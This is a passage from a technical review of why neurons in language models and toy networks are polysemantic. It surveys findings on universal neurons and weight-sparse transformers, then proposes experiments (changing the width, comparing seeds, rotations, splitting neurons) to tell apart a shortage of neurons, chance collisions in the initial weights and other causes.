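Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five GPT-2 models that started from different random weights. For each neuron in one model, they found the neuron in each of the other models whose activations correlated with it most closely over 100 million tokens. Because searching through so many neurons produces some correlation by chance, they subtracted the best correlation they found after randomly rotating the other model's layers. If the remaining correlation averaged more than 0.5, they called the neuron *universal*.

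Few neurons met this standard. The share was just over 1% in GPT-2 medium (1,253 of 98,304), 4.16% in GPT-2 small and 1.26% in Pythia-160M. These numbers depend on the cutoff. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar test to GPT-2 small a quarter of the way through training and found that 9.6% of neurons passed with a cutoff of 0.4, 4.7% with 0.5 and 2.0% with 0.6.

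Universal neurons usually had a clear interpretation. Many responded to one particular word. Others responded to a letter of the alphabet, a comma just before the current word, a position in the text or a topic such as medicine. Universal neurons' values before the activation function were usually negative and occasionally very positive. Their biases were strongly negative, like those of the monosemantic neurons in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*. Gurnee and colleagues regard these properties as signs of monosemanticity, but they did not measure it directly.

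The other neurons typically had a symmetric distribution with a kurtosis of about 3, so they too look like mixtures of many features. A researcher who inspects only the examples that activate a neuron most strongly sees the tail of this distribution, which might contain only a few unrelated things.

The low rate at which these mixtures recur doesn't favour either chance or a shortage of neurons as the explanation. The initial weights seem to determine which neuron carries which mixture, but they would also do so in a network with too few neurons, because such a network has many equally good ways to arrange its features.

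Duplicate neurons are harder to reconcile with a shortage of neurons. Gurnee and colleagues observed 105 neurons that responded to the marker at the beginning of a text, and many near duplicates for individual words. A network short of neurons would seem unlikely to use so many for one feature. Dropout is not an obvious cause of the duplication, because these models applied it to the output of each layer of neurons and not to the neurons themselves. Weight decay could be a cause, since it favours spreading a computation over several neurons. Some of the duplicates could also be left over from an earlier stage of training.

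But very few of the duplicates had nearly identical weights. Gurnee and colleagues think this fits better with two other possibilities. Several neurons may estimate the same feature with partly independent errors, so that their average is more accurate. Or the duplicates may all respond to a common feature while each also responds to its own set of rarer ones. In the second case, even a universal neuron could be polysemantic.

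Larger models don't seem to have more clearly monosemantic neurons. *Learning Towards Emergence* (2025) sampled 1,000 neurons from each of several model sizes and compared each neuron's response to the feature it responds to most strongly with its responses overall. That feature stood out less in larger models. Larger models have more neurons, but they may also represent more features, so this result is compatible with a shortage of neurons and with other causes.

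### Interference that recurs across models

In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong, Lai and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to look for pairs of features that are unrelated in meaning but interfere with each other in Pythia-70M and GPT-2 small. The two models shared some of these patterns, which also predicted effects in much larger Llama and Gemma models. Chance should not produce the same overlaps in different models, and Gong and colleagues conclude that polysemanticity is not "purely stochastic".

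The cause has to be something the models have in common, which rules out their initial weights. Architecture alone is also a poor explanation, because a transformer treats all words alike before training, apart from random differences, so nothing in its design makes two particular features more likely to overlap. The design can affect how much features overlap, but which ones overlap has to depend on the data.

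All of these models were trained on large collections of text, so many of the same features occurred together in their training data. Features that often occur together can cause hedging in sparse autoencoders. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* attributes *feature splitting*, in which several latents divide one feature, to the same need to keep the error low with few active latents. Some of the recurring interference might therefore come from the autoencoders and not from the models' neurons.

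A shortage of neurons could also explain why interference recurs, even between features with unrelated meanings. When neurons are scarce, overlap does the least harm between features that are seldom active at the same time. Which features those are depends on the text, so different models could learn to overlap the same ones.

Tokenization might contribute, because unrelated meanings can share a word form. For example, features for lending and for riversides may both be active on "bank". The model families have different vocabularies, so identical tokens can't be the whole explanation, although common words are usually single tokens in all of them.

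Shared data, including the spelling of words, therefore seems the most likely source of the interference that recurs. Chance is an unlikely cause of that interference, but we can't tell from this how much of the remaining interference is due to chance.

Interference recurs across models even though most neurons don't. In a layer without special axes, this could be because the data lead different models to similar arrangements of encodings, while the initial weights determine how each arrangement is oriented and hence what each neuron responds to. This explanation is harder to apply to neurons with their own activation function.

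### Networks with few connections

A different approach is to change how a model trains and see whether its neurons become easier to interpret. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this with small language models trained on Python code in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually kept fewer weights, down to about one in a thousand in the sparsest models. They also limited activations so that about one in four was nonzero.

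To see how the models did specific tasks, the researchers removed as much of each model as they could while keeping its performance on the task. On average over 20 tasks, the remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model (one without the limit on weights) with a similar training loss. One task was to close a quotation with the right kind of quotation mark. In its circuit, one neuron detected quotation marks and another was positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. The second neuron stores two features by sign, as in a benign collision, but these features are closely related and the model uses the difference between them.

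Only some of the neurons and other units in these circuits were monosemantic on all the training data. In the circuits for more complex tasks, concepts were often spread over several units that also did other things, though much less than in dense models. Gao and colleagues suggest that a little superposition may be useful, or that the models may still be too narrow. Incidental polysemanticity is another possible explanation, because keeping only the largest weights resembles the competition under an L1 penalty, so an early random advantage could decide which weights survive.

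The constraint on weights also distinguishes the neuron axes from other directions, since rotating a layer with few connections would generally require many more. Better alignment with these axes could therefore explain the clearer neurons. Gao and colleagues found that widening a model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved its performance and interpretability. Both the shortage and chance explanations predict this. Under the chance explanation, interpretability improves because collisions become rarer in wider layers.

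Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) compare models of equal width in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*. They set one nonzero weight at a time to zero and recorded where this changed the model's predictions. A language model then wrote a rule describing when the weight mattered. The rule could cover at most half of the positions in the text. Restoring the weight only where the rule applied had to undo at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else had to undo no more than 25%. The table shows the share of sampled weights with a rule that met these requirements.

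| Model | On the text used to write the rule | Reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse code model of Gao and colleagues | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense model trained on simple stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The two story models have the same architecture, so the sparse model's advantage doesn't come from having more neurons. How tangled a network becomes must therefore depend on more than its width. This doesn't rule out a shortage of neurons in the dense model, because sparse models usually perform worse for their size and may represent fewer features. The experiment also tests weights rather than neurons, and a neuron with several interpretable weights can still be polysemantic.

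Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also cite earlier work on the Softmax Linear Unit, an activation function that increased the share of neurons that respond to a single concept without hurting performance. This suggests that some polysemanticity in ordinary language models is avoidable. But we can't tell from this increase what happened to the features on the remaining neurons.

Neither approach is an easy fix for large models. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues struggled to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

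### Changes during training

If a network's neurons start out responding to random mixtures of features, training could separate those features, or it could add new features faster than it separates the old ones. Ait Hou and Hwa mention that Wu and colleagues (2025) tracked how polysemanticity emerges during training. Other studies have tracked related properties.

*TopK Language Models* (2025) examined a 24-layer model that keeps only the largest activations in some of its layers. The paper measured the variety of words and meanings that activate each neuron. Values at the low end fell during training, so the most specialised neurons became more specialised. This may not apply to the typical neuron, or to models that don't restrict their activations in this way.

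Nandan and colleagues followed universal neurons in five GPT-2 small models during training. The share of neurons that were universal rose only slightly, from 4.7% after 100,000 steps to 5.7% after 300,000. More than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at a later one, and in the last two layers more than 90% were. Switching off the universal neurons harmed predictions far more than switching off all the other neurons, even though the others are much more numerous.

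This stability is consistent with early overlaps that persist through training, but any network that has largely settled would look similar. The first checkpoint comes a quarter of the way through training. In the L1 model, neurons stop competing for a feature once only one of its weights remains nonzero, so a study of chance overlaps would need much earlier checkpoints. It would also have to follow the non-universal neurons, since those are the ones that might respond to accidental mixtures of features.

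### Which trained models show incidental polysemanticity

Shi and colleagues write that researchers studying incidental polysemanticity observed the mechanism "in trained models", but they cite only Lecomte, Thaman and their colleagues, and name no language or vision model. The trained networks in *Incidental polysemanticity* are small autoencoders with 256 artificial features, so the phrase most likely refers to toy networks like these. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* ends with a call for research on how far networks trained for real tasks could avoid polysemanticity, and how much performance they would lose by doing so.

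Papers on language models also cite this work. Haider and colleagues cite it for the claim that initial weights can cause polysemanticity even when a network has enough capacity, but their experiments don't test this. The findings on recurring neurons, recurring interference and sparse training are all consistent with more than one cause of polysemanticity, and none of these studies traces a polysemantic neuron in a language or vision model to a chance overlap in its initial weights.

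## Experiments that would tell the causes apart

To find out why a neuron is polysemantic, we can change something that matters under one explanation but not under another, and see whether the polysemanticity changes. *Incidental polysemanticity* leaves open whether we can distinguish chance overlaps from a shortage of neurons using only a network's final weights, or whether we also need to know how training went. If we know the features, we can learn a lot from the final weights. But some causes produce the same patterns in the weights, and we can only tell them apart by training further.

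Researchers have run parts of several of the tests below. Designs and calculations without a source are new suggestions that nobody has checked by experiment.

### Changing the width

If a shortage of neurons causes sharing, sharing should end when the number of neurons $m$ is close to the number of features $n$. Chance collisions under an L1 penalty should instead leave about $n^2/4m$ shared neurons, so the number of shared neurons should halve each time $m$ doubles.

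The difference is small in narrow networks. If every feature sits on one neuron and $m$ is less than $n$, at least $n - m$ neurons must carry two features. For chance, we can reuse the earlier count in which $n$ features fill $2m$ places at random. With 256 features, the two numbers are:

| Neurons $m$ | Fewest shared neurons possible | Expected from chance |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 128 | 128 |
| 160 | 96 | 102 |
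| 192 | 64 | 85 |
| 256 | 0 | 64 |
| 512 | 0 | 32 |
| 1,024 | 0 | 16 |

A sweep that stopped just below $m = n$ would therefore miss most of the difference. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues tested the informative half of the range, from 256 to 4,096 neurons, and found the predicted tail. Sharing that continues past $m = n$ is evidence against a shortage of neurons as the cause, but it doesn't establish that the cause is chance, because misaligned axes or a task that rewards mixing can also produce polysemantic neurons at any width.

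The choice of measure can also mislead. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, wider networks had more monosemantic neurons, but the fraction of neurons that were monosemantic peaked at one neuron per feature and then fell. The authors suspect that the widest networks needed more training. A plot of the fraction alone might suggest that extra neurons cause polysemanticity, so it is better to report how many features share a neuron and to count idle neurons separately.

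A layer can store $n$ features in $n$ neurons but may need more neurons to compute with them, so $m = n$ is not always the right threshold. For example, Shi and colleagues point out that computing an absolute value without sharing neurons takes two ReLU neurons per feature, one for each sign, so a layer has enough neurons for that task only when $m \geq 2n$.

Shi and colleagues also describe a width test by Stevinson and colleagues (2026), who studied adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an input designed to cause an error. When the layer had as many dimensions as classes to represent, the learned directions became perpendicular, and all 1,000 attacks failed. This supports a shortage of dimensions as the cause of overlapping *directions* in that network, but the neurons could still be at an angle to those directions.

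### Comparing runs with different seeds

A *seed* is a number that fixes the random choices in a training run, including the initial weights. If chance picks the 64 or so shared pairs in each run of the L1 model with 256 features and 256 neurons, two runs with different seeds should have about 0.125 pairs in common on average, as calculated earlier. Ten runs allow 45 comparisons, which should give about 5.6 common pairs in total. The total would exceed 12 by chance less than 1% of the time. If the data fully determined the pairs, the total would be 2,880.

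But the comparison can't distinguish chance from a shortage of neurons if the features are interchangeable, as they are in that model. When all features are equally frequent and equally important, nothing in the data favours one pair over another, so the pairs would differ between runs even if a shortage forced the features to share.

This test therefore needs data with some structure. When neurons are scarce, features that seldom occur together are better suited to sharing one, and Scherlis and colleagues report that features of similar importance are more likely to be in superposition. We would expect such pairs to recur from run to run. They would also recur if the data favoured mixing those features for another reason, such as a strong correlation. Recurrence is therefore evidence against chance, but it doesn't distinguish a shortage of neurons from correlated data.

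A stronger test of chance as the cause is to predict before training which features will share a neuron. The experimenter assigns each feature to the neuron where its initial weight is largest in magnitude, then predicts that the features with the strongest positive and strongest negative weights at each neuron will share it, if both exist. With 256 features and 256 neurons, this gives about 40 predicted pairs per run. If the features with the strongest initial weights always keep their neurons, all 40 pairs should be among the 64 present after training, and the other 24 should involve features that did not keep their first neuron. A random list of 40 pairs would contain 0.08 correct ones on average.

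We can also swap one feature's initial weights between two neurons. The feature should then end up on the other neuron. As a control, we can keep the initial weights and change only the order of the training data. Under the chance explanation, most pairs should stay the same.

The studies of universal neurons compared language models trained from different random seeds, but they matched neurons without a list of the features each one carried. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2026), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, conclude that measures that map one network's representation onto another's must first separate the features in superposition to uncover how similar the networks are. Matching neurons could therefore make two networks with the same features appear to differ.

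### Looking for a rotation

*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* illustrates how a layer can be polysemantic just because its perpendicular features don't line up with the neurons. In such a layer, some rotation puts each feature on its own axis. When we know the encodings, we can check for this from their dot products alone, because rotation never changes them. Two features with opposite signs on one neuron have a dot product of $-1$, so no rotation can separate them. A successful rotation therefore points to misaligned axes rather than collisions or a shortage of neurons.

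When no rotation works, the capacities defined by Scherlis and colleagues can help. In a typical L1 network with 256 features and 256 neurons, 128 features each have a neuron to themselves and a capacity of 1, while the other 128 share neurons and have a capacity of ½ each. The total is 192, which leaves 64 dimensions unused. A network that was short of neurons should have used all 256 dimensions. If neurons are shared while capacity is unused, training did not find a less crowded arrangement that was available, and the final weights are enough to show this.

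The rotation test could fail when each input contains only one feature, even if the axes are the main cause. Negative dot products between encodings do no harm on such inputs, so training need not make the encodings perpendicular. Inputs with several active features avoid this problem because negative dot products then cause errors.

If we don't know the features, we have to search for the rotation, which in 256 dimensions means adjusting 32,640 angles, and the result can be misleading. According to Shi and colleagues, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) found that the inputs that most strongly activate a random direction share a coherent pattern about as often as those that most strongly activate a trained neuron. New axes that look meaningful are therefore weak evidence. It would be safer to fit the rotation on half of the data and have someone score the axes on the other half without knowing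 which came from the search and which from a random rotation. The studies of image classifiers described earlier ran only the reverse test, a random rotation of the neuron axes.

### Counting recoverable features

Recovering more than $m$ features from $m$ neurons would show superposition directly. Shi and colleagues define the *packing degree* as the largest number of overlapping features that one decoder can recover to a stated accuracy, divided by the number of dimensions. A value above 1 means that the layer holds more features than it has dimensions. In the L1 network above, only the 128 features on shared neurons overlap with another feature, so the packing degree is 0.5. A network that stores 512 features in opposite pairs on 256 neurons has a packing degree of 2.

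The number of features counted in a layer depends on the decoder. For uncorrelated features, the shares of variance that linear readouts explain can add up to at most $m$, the number of neurons. If each readout has to explain at least 90% of its feature's variance, linear readouts can recover at most 111 uncorrelated features from 100 neurons. If linear probes recovered 300 concepts from 100 neurons at that accuracy, the concepts would have to be correlated, so the result wouldn't show that the layer stores 300 separate features.

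Rare features can cause the opposite mistake. Suppose a feature is 1 on 1% of inputs and 0 on the rest. A readout that is always off by 0.1 would still classify every input correctly with a cutoff at 0.5. But its squared error is 0.01, about the same as the feature's variance, so it explains essentially none of that variance. Experimenters therefore have to choose the error measure and the tolerance in advance.

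A low training loss can't replace the count. Braun and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 ReLU neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features. Its loss was lower than that of a network that handles 50 features perfectly and ignores the rest, which they took as a sign that it computed more functions than it had neurons. As Shi and colleagues recount, Bhagat and colleagues (2026) showed that the set-up had added a linear mixture of the features to the correct output, and that the advantage disappeared without this mixture.

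Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) trained a similar network without the mixture. With the usual squared error, the network handled half of the features and dropped the others, so features didn't share neurons even when there were twice as many features as neurons. With the fourth power of the error instead, each neuron served 10 to 12 features. A shortage of neurons therefore doesn't guarantee polysemanticity, because it also depends on how the loss treats large errors.

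### Making paired features occur together

*Incidental polysemanticity* reports no experiment on how co-occurrence affects sharing, although its authors and a commenter agreed that one would be worthwhile.

One design is to train the L1 network, note which features share a neuron, and retrain it from the same initial weights on data in which half of those pairs sometimes appear together. The other pairs are the control. Each feature should appear as often as before, so that only the co-occurrence changes.

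If chance caused the sharing, then by the earlier calculation the treated pairs should separate once the fraction of each feature's occurrences that include its partner is well above $\lambda$. Below that, most should stay together. If a shortage of neurons caused it, the treated features should change partners while the total number of shared neurons stays about the same, so it is important to record which features share as well as how many. If the data favour mixing, as when two features nearly always occur together under an L1 penalty, the treated pairs should become more likely to share.

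Making all the features more frequent would be simpler, but it would change too much at once. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* did this with 512 features compressed into 64 input dimensions. The number of monosemantic neurons peaked when each feature was active on about 3% of inputs, or 16 features at a time, and fell almost to zero by about 128. The commenter had predicted the opposite trend, but for a network without the compressed input. With so many features active, 64 numbers don't contain enough information to recover them all exactly, so the network probably switched to a different method.

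*The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* attributes mixing to co-occurrence rather than correlation. Changing only how often two features occur together also changes their correlation, so testing this claim requires changing their individual frequencies too. For example, two features that are each active 10% of the time and occur together 1% of the time have a correlation of zero. If each is active 5% of the time and they still occur together 1% of the time, the correlation rises to 0.16.

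### Changing the penalty, the noise or the optimiser

*What Causes Polysemanticity?* found that regularisation and noise can each cause incidental polysemanticity, so removing one may have little effect if the other is still present. The comparison therefore needs a network with neither.

Switching off the L1 penalty after the collisions have formed is more informative than training the original model without it from the start. Training without the penalty would be a misleading test, because every neuron would then respond to every feature.

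After that, nothing holds the pairs together, and two features that sometimes co-occur should separate if there is an idle neuron. If the features are independent and each is active 5% of the time, separating them would take about ten times as long as learning a feature. In a network that is short of neurons, the pairs could not separate because no neuron would be idle.

The cleanest test for noise is to replace $\pm\sigma$ noise with normally distributed noise of the same variance. By the earlier calculation, only $\pm\sigma$ noise favours single neurons, so the encodings should become less concentrated. Tests of the optimiser should compare networks with equal loss, because SGD can need many more steps than Adam. Switching from Adam to SGD should increase mixing mainly in linear layers.

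Most published comparisons cover only part of what is needed to tell the causes apart. Caples and Neuhaus changed the optimiser but measured kurtosis, which can't detect when two features share a neuron. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* compared an L1 penalty with a change in the initial biases and counted monosemantic neurons.

### Starting with one feature per neuron

Another test is to give every feature its own neuron at the start, add a little noise to the weights, and train as usual. If features come to share neurons again as the loss falls, sharing helps reduce the loss. If chance collisions were the cause, each feature should keep its own neuron, since the network starts with no collisions.

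Mixing should return under dropout, because in the tied autoencoder even a slight rotation away from the neuron axes lowers the expected error, so there is no barrier to mixing. It should also return on a task such as multiplying two inputs. When there are fewer neurons than features, only $m$ features can start with their own neuron, and the rest should share those neurons if they are sparse enough for sharing to lower the error.

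The noise at the start is necessary because, in a tied autoencoder, a feature whose weights are all exactly zero receives no gradient, so training would never add it, however useful it was. Small noise may still be too little to cross a barrier between the starting point and a better mixed solution, so if the features stay separate, we should also compare the final loss with that of networks trained from random weights. In a layer without special axes, random batches might slowly rotate the encodings without reducing the loss, so we can say that training favours the mixing only if the loss falls.

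*The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* comes closest to running this test. Its small autoencoder started out nearly monosemantic and became polysemantic as its error fell. That result concerns latents, and nobody appears to have done the same for the neurons of a language or vision model.

### Splitting a shared neuron

*Incidental polysemanticity* proposes repairing a neuron that represents two features by accident by duplicating it and halving the outgoing weights of both copies, so that later layers receive the same input as before. It then suggests adding a little noise to each copy's incoming weights and training for a few more steps, in the hope that each copy will end up with one of the features. The post doesn't report trying this.

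In the post's own model, the method should work about half the time. Incoming and outgoing weights are tied there, so we would have to divide all of them by $\sqrt{2}$. A feature that had weight 1 on the original neuron then has 0.71 on each copy, and its partner has $-0.71$ on each. The L1 penalty makes the copies compete for each feature, which stays only on the copy where noise made its weight slightly larger. With one feature per input, the two features don't influence each other, so they end up on the same copy half the time. A second round of splitting would leave about a quarter of the original pairs together.

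The new competition would also take more than a few steps. If the noise makes a feature's two weights differ by 0.01, the competition lasts about $3.4/\lambda$, compared with about $1/\lambda$ for the original one. A difference of 0.1 shortens it to $1.7/\lambda$.

Splitting a neuron into two copies can separate features that share it, even when an idle neuron doesn't help. Moving a feature towards an idle neuron increases the penalty at first, which keeps the features together. After the split, each copy already has half of the feature's weight, and shifting that weight towards either copy lowers the penalty from the start.

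However, splitting adds a neuron, so it would also help a network short of neurons. To keep the width constant, we can delete an idle neuron for every neuron we split. The L1 network with 256 neurons should have about 64 idle neurons and about 64 to split. If a network has no idle neurons to delete, that suggests a shortage.

### What each cause predicts

The table summarises the predictions for a network with known features. Most follow from the mechanisms and have no experiment behind them yet.

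| Test | Shortage | Chance collisions | Misaligned axes | Dropout | Initial weights barely move | Task or data favour mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widen past $m = n$ | Sharing ends | Falls as $1/m$ | No change | Can persist | No change | Persists |
| Change the seed | Pairs can recur | New pairs | New mixtures | New mixtures | New mixtures | Mixtures recur |
| Rotate | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Can succeed | Roughly, if $m$ is much larger than $n$ | Depends on the task |
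| Count above $m$ | Yes, if features share | No | No | No | No | Not needed |
| Raise co-occurrence of pairs | Partners change | Pairs separate | No change | Little change | No change | Can increase sharing |
| Swap training settings | Sharing remains | Depends on penalty or noise | Depends on what sets the axes | Falls without dropout | Falls with smaller initial weights | Usually remains |
| Start with one feature per neuron | Missing features join | Stays separate | No pull either way | Mixing returns | Stays separate | Mixing returns |
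| Split at constant width | No idle neurons | About half separate | Copies stay mixed | Copies stay mixed | Copies barely change | Copies stay mixed |

No single row of the table separates all the causes. If a network starts monosemantic and its neurons become mixed again, the cause could be dropout or the task, and retraining without dropout would show which. If the same pairs of features repeatedly share neurons, the cause could be a shortage of neurons or correlated data, but only sharing caused by a shortage should disappear in a wider network. A network can also have several causes at once. If widening it removes most of the sharing and the rest falls as $1/m$, both a shortage and chance probably contributed.

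### When nobody knows the number of features

In a real model, the main obstacle is that we don't know $n$, so we can't tell when $m$ passes it. The value of $n$ may also grow with the model, since a wider network can learn features that a narrower one didn't. Shi and colleagues write that nobody has measured how much each explanation contributes to polysemanticity in a trained model.

Sparse autoencoders don't reveal how many features there are, because the researcher chooses how many latents to train and one feature may occupy several of them. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* argues that this splitting can happen even in narrow autoencoders, although earlier work had associated it with wide ones. Labels are also unreliable because, as Ait Hou and Hwa documented, two apparently different features may only share a word.

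One way around the problem is to plant the features. In a fully artificial dataset, as in the toy models, the experimenter knows $n$ exactly. The experimenter could also plant a few hundred made-up words in ordinary training text, each with its own consistent meaning, and see which of them end up on the same neurons. This wouldn't locate $m = n$, because the total number of features would still be unknown, but the experimenter could change how often particular pairs occur together and compare those pairs across seeds.

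Networks built to carry out a known algorithm could also serve as controls. Shi and colleagues describe a construction by Hänni and colleagues (2024) that detects every pair of active inputs. Each ReLU neuron receives a random subset of the inputs and has a bias of $-1$, so it becomes active when at least two of them are on. To detect a particular pair, the readout averages the neurons connected to both inputs. These neurons are polysemantic by design, so a test would be wrong if it attributed their polysemanticity to an accident of training.

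Splitting neurons, changing the dropout rate and predicting pairs from the initial weights are all tests that don't require knowing $n$. Predicting pairs would be difficult in the later layers of a deep network, though, because the features those layers respond to don't exist until the earlier layers have learned something.

### A small protocol

A reasonable first step is to check the tests on a network where chance collisions should be the cause of polysemanticity. The tied autoencoder of Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues would suit this, with 256 features, one per input, and a penalty of $\lambda = 0.01$ in the loss. The check would use ten networks at each of three widths (256, 512 and 1,024), with their initial weights saved and each network trained for about ten times as long as the competition between weights should take.

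To measure polysemanticity, calculate an effective number of features for each neuron $k$ that isn't idle:

$$N_k = \frac{\big(\sum_i W_{ik}^2\big)^2}{\sum_i W_{ik}^4}$$

$N_k$ is 1 for a neuron with one feature, 2 for a neuron with two equally strong features, and about 86 for a neuron in a randomly rotated layer with 256 features and 256 neurons. A neuron counts as shared if $N_k$ is above 1.5. The score from *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* would not work here because it ignores negative responses, so a neuron with weights $+1$ and $-1$ would get a perfect score for monosemanticity. Ignoring negative responses was not a problem for the ReLU neurons the score was designed for, but here it would miss every benign collision.

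Three more experiments use the networks with 256 neurons:

- Train ten networks that start with one feature per neuron and weight noise of 0.01.
- Retrain the original ten from their saved weights, with half of the shared pairs appearing together in 10% of each feature's occurrences.
- Split every shared neuron in the original ten, delete an idle neuron for each, and continue training.

The protocol needs 50 training runs and ten continuations, all of them small. The number of shared neurons at width 256 should vary by about 4 from run to run, so the average of ten runs should be accurate to within 2 or 3. These results would count against each cause:

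| Cause | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Shortage | About 32 shared neurons remain at width 512, and 16 at 1,024 |
| Chance collisions | Few of the 40 or so pairs predicted from the initial weights appear, or the treated pairs don't separate |
| Misaligned axes | The features on shared neurons have capacities near ½ |
| Noise or dropout | Sharing appears in these networks, which have neither |
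| Initial weights barely move | The final encodings have a cosine similarity of only about 0.2 with the initial ones |
| Task or data favour mixing | Networks that start with one feature per neuron stay that way, with no higher loss |

In the splitting experiment, about 320 of the 640 shared neurons should separate. If the number is far from half, the account of how the penalty resolves the competition is wrong or incomplete.

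If the tests give the expected results, researchers could next try them on the 2022 networks that stayed polysemantic at low learning rates, since those networks' features are also known.
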